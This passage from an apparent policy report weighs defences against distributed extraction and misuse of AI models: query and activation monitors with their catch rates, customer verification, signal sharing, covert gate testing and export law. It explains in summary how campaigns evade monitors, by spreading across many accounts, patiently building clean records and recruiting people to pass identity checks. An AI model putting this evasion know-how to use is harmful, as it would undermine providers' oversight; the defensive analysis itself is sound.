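In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used a public log of real chatbot conversations to look for distillation. Each week, the monitor searched for accounts whose topics had shifted together and compared them with the most closely coordinated groups of honest users from earlier weeks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI read the model's internal activity while it worked. This caught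 more of the harmful passages than the 72.7 percent that a second language model found by reading the text.

| What the monitor examines | Share caught | Honest use wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests across accounts, with 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 81–87% of attacks | 2.4–3.1% of conversations |
| The same, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | 66% of attacks | 1.5% of conversations |
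| Requests without account information | More than 76% of harmful aims | Less than 0.2% of requests |
| Topics that shift together across accounts | 86–100% of weeks with a simple campaign | About 2% of weeks without one |
| The model's internal activity | 93% of harmful passages | Set to flag at most 5% of sessions |

The rows measure different things, so they do not show which monitor is best. The monitor in the last row could flag up to 500 honest sessions a day in a tier with 10,000 daily sessions, which is too many for staff to read. It would work better for automatic decisions, such as pausing a session, or as one signal among several.

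Scale is a problem for most of these methods. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign controlled 14 to 50 percent of the accounts. When its share fell to 2.5 percent or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. A campaign with 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts would control only 0.05 percent.

The results are much better when another signal has already identified part of a campaign. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found at least 96 percent of all of them, though its thresholds were set more precisely than a provider could manage in practice. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) did something similar using only the times at which requests began and answers ended. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes. But timing shows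 only that accounts run on the same software, so a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts looks identical.

Honest testing also looks like distillation. Khilar simulated ordinary customers who ran a standard set of mathematics problems on a model from three or ten accounts, and these customers set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks. In November an anonymous developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The developer suspected that the company's automatic quality tests had prompted the accusation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) stresses that none of the story is verified, and Anthropic had not commented. If the developer is right, this is the sort of mistake we would expect from Khilar's results.

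Providers need many days of records to reliably tell distillation from honest heavy use, so those that keep no records cannot do it. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a distillation session with an honest heavy user's work and finds them hard to tell apart on more than half of the features it lists.

### Checking who is behind the account

In GAO's licensing tests, site visits stopped flimsy front companies except where the inspector accepted the applicant's promises. A security firm may have no premises worth visiting, so a provider would usually learn more from a live interview. The reviewer could ask the firm's testers to talk through a recent job and then call the client.

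An interview would not expose employees who don't know who they really work for, like the staff of the Russian front centre in Latin America. Seeing a live person also proves little without questions about the work. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that resellers' agents have recruited real people in poor countries to complete identity checks in person.

Extra checks are hardest on small applicants, who have the fewest documents and the least time. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that the tighter verification Anthropic announced in February applies to educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Small, honest applicants need those routes too. An interview would do less harm if a provider offered it in place of paperwork that a two-person firm can't produce.

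A provider could also start every customer with limited access and widen it as the customer builds a record. This gives monitors the history they need and makes a front do weeks of convincing work before it gets wider access. The weakness is that a front may build a clean record just by being patient. Masters Pharmaceutical's limits had the same flaw, because they relied on each pharmacy's past orders. It would be safer to widen access only after someone has confirmed several jobs with the owners of the systems the customer tested.

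Waiting for access is hard on an honest firm that a hospital has called in during an attack. Temporary access for one job and one named system would meet most of the firm's need. OpenAI already lists limiting customers to approved uses ("approved-use scoping") among the controls it pairs with its most permissive models.

Named users would help especially against diversion. If each login belongs to one employee, a provider can notice when an employee is working in two countries at once, or when the same person appears at three supposedly separate customers. When an American bank forced Danske to close one shell company's account, the owner carried on through three others. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring across requests needs either reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

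The drawback of identifying each user is that it creates a log of what each employee asked, which could interest a court, a rival or the employee's own manager. For ordinary tiers, the customer could keep the names and give the provider a fixed code for each person. That won't work for the most dangerous tier, because a front organization would control its own list of names.

The most intrusive proposal in this group would require customers to disclose their own customers. Past cases strongly support it. Chipmakers checked their distributors but could not trace their chips after the second resale, and Danske's correspondent banks processed payments for companies whose owners they could not name. According to CNAS, commercial services that route requests among several models hold the records that would identify the real user, but have no obligation to share them.

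A security firm has good reason to refuse to share its client list, which shows whose systems may have weaknesses. As a reasonable compromise, the firm could record the client behind each job and name that client only when a provider has a specific concern. The provider should then ask the client directly rather than rely on the firm, because Danske's account managers gave their correspondent banks some very unhelpful answers.

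### Sharing signals, reporting suspects and testing the gates

Sharing signals addresses the aggregation gap, which no company can close alone. Pooled data also helped banks in Project Aurora's simulation. CNAS proposes an industry forum in which AI developers, cloud companies and routing services would exchange signs of distillation as they appear. They could compare prompts without revealing them by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. If two companies hold the same hash, they have received the same prompt. Changing a single word changes the hash completely, so this works best on campaigns that reuse prompts word for word.

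Antitrust law is one of two American laws that make companies nervous about sharing information. It restricts agreements among competitors, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. The government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote an exemption into law the next year. The exemption does not clearly cover distillation, because people who copy a model this way abuse a commercial service and need no malware.

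The other law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far that exception covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on both laws, though it concedes that guidance can clarify the exceptions but not widen them.

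Permission to share information may not be enough to get companies to do it. Thousands of American banks have registered to exchange information about suspects, but very few of their reports mention an exchange. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could lose every supplier in a day. Companies should share facts, such as a payment card that appears on 200 accounts, and leave each recipient to investigate. Sharing a list of banned customers would be much more dangerous for honest customers.

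AI providers could be required to report suspicious customers to the government, and protected from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, as banks are. The rule has a mixed record for banks because they file millions of reports and the authorities follow up few of them. Limiting the duty to the highest access tiers would avoid most of that problem, since a tier of 1,000 organizations might produce ten reports a year. But the government would still have to act on the reports, which Norway's security service failed to do with the list that named Breivik.

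Privacy is a serious objection to such reporting, because a tester's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network. The first report could be limited to the customer's identity and the reason for suspicion, and the government could be required to get a court order to see the requests. The government should also share information with companies. CNAS wants the National Security Agency to tell them who is behind suspicious accounts and reseller networks. Intelligence exposed the BBC China's cargo, but the Matrix Churchill case shows how long an agency may withhold what it knows.

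Of these proposals, covert testing by a public body perhaps has the best record for its cost. GAO found holes that no regulator had noticed, and its reports forced at least some changes. CNAS suggests that companies jointly hire testers to attack their platforms. That would also be useful, but a company can keep an embarrassing result to itself.

Such a body would need to send many more fronts than GAO did. If a provider rejected all of 30 invented applicants, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Some fronts should also be convincing enough to get in, and then do harmless things that ought to alarm a monitor. GAO's investigators used their licences to arrange purchases but stopped before taking delivery, so their tests provide little evidence about later monitoring. Companies could fairly complain about wasted staff time.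 A detailed public report would also help real fronts prepare, so the testers could publish the failure rates and give the details only to the providers.

### Quietly altered answers

A provider that suspects a customer is a front could leave the account open and give it slightly worse answers. The front doesn't learn that anyone has noticed, so it has no reason to come back under another name. If the front is copying the model, it also pays for bad training data.

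Masters trimmed suspicious orders, which hid the original requests from the DEA. An AI provider that relied on altered answers would be similarly tempted to treat the problem as solved and tell nobody.

The harm to honest suspects is a much bigger problem. In the small tier above, four suspects in five were honest. One might be a hospital's security team, which would get wrong advice about a real flaw without knowing why. A banned customer at least knows that something has happened to their account and can object. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 of them, or about 3 percent. That figure doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because some people with a good case never appeal and reviewers make mistakes too.

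Providers have gentler ways to investigate a suspect without warning it. Khilar proposes a test in which the provider delays the end of some answers, chosen at random, by a fraction of a second. If another account's requests then start late too, the same program is probably running both accounts. Honest customers wait slightly longer but still get the correct answer. Deliberately wrong answers about security flaws would be hard to justify at any level of suspicion, because a provider sure enough to give them would be sure enough to close the account.

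### The case for broad access

Most of these proposals would make it harder to get access. OpenAI has argued that this is a drawback, because small companies, hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software also have flaws to fix, and attackers will get capable models sooner or later. It therefore prefers objective, increasingly automatic checks, and expects access to broaden as verification and monitoring improve.

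The older cases support part of this. GAO's company got through in Texas on personal judgement, and staff at Masters used theirs to release hundreds of orders that a computer had stopped. Objective criteria also protect applicants from favouritism. But the formation firms and banks that sent everybody the same list of documents were poor at recognizing risk. Fronts can also study published criteria in advance, and officials in two states stopped GAO by asking questions that its investigators had not prepared for.

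OpenAI's argument is strongest for its lower tier. With that tier's safeguards, the general model completed very few of the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's test. A front organization gains little from lower-tier access, so automatic checks are a sensible tradeoff there. The upper tier's small number of customers is a protection that OpenAI would lose if it applied the same principle to that tier.

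### Penalties and the gap in export law

CNAS thinks detection will fail unless the people behind the accounts also face consequences. It recommends putting resellers on the Entity List first. Because some may close and reopen under a new name, it would have American providers look harder at any newcomer that shares staff, payment channels or equipment with a listed reseller. If Chinese developers kept copying American models, it would have the government impose full financial sanctions on them.

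However, a listing may not stop a provider from answering a reseller's requests. American export rules control items such as chips, software and technical information. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives answers, but the model stays on the provider's server. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not currently treat such a service, or cloud computing generally, as a controlled item. The bureau's November rule on remote access applies its conditions to advanced chips, so it doesn't obviously fill this gap.

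Officials may read their powers more broadly than CNAS does. In June, after CNAS published its analysis, the administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren calls these restrictions export controls. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled items, including through cloud services and AI models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the second bill unanimously in April 2026, but in June CNAS was still urging Congress to enact both.

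The president could act sooner by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An order could then forbid American companies to provide AI services to named foreign organizations. Like the Entity List, the order would work best against organizations that use their own names instead of working through a front.

### Can anyone beat the resellers?

Uren doubts that any of this will have much effect, because as long as so many people will pay resellers for access, somebody will find a way around any restriction short of a total ban. The resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and the records that distillers buy are a by-product of that trade. Uren argues that the June restrictions probably stopped Chinese distillation of Anthropic's two models, but only by stopping nearly everyone else from using them too.

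Uren finds penalties on named companies more promising but doubts that Washington will impose them. In June, Reuters reported that the US government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. British intelligence officers protected Matrix Churchill's licences for a different reason, but in both cases the government put another interest ahead of stopping the buyer.

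Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published three months later, is the best evidence against this pessimism. It reported early signs that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it knows about, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even so, a reseller can keep operating and still become a poor source of training data, which CNAS would count as a success.

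Uren is probably right about ordinary accounts, which are cheap and easy to replace. Verified access is harder to resell. A reseller needs many customers and a steady supply of new accounts, but the more customers share one approved account, the less its activity looks like a single firm's work. If an account required a year-old company, two certified testers and a real client, the reseller could not replace it the same day a provider closed it.
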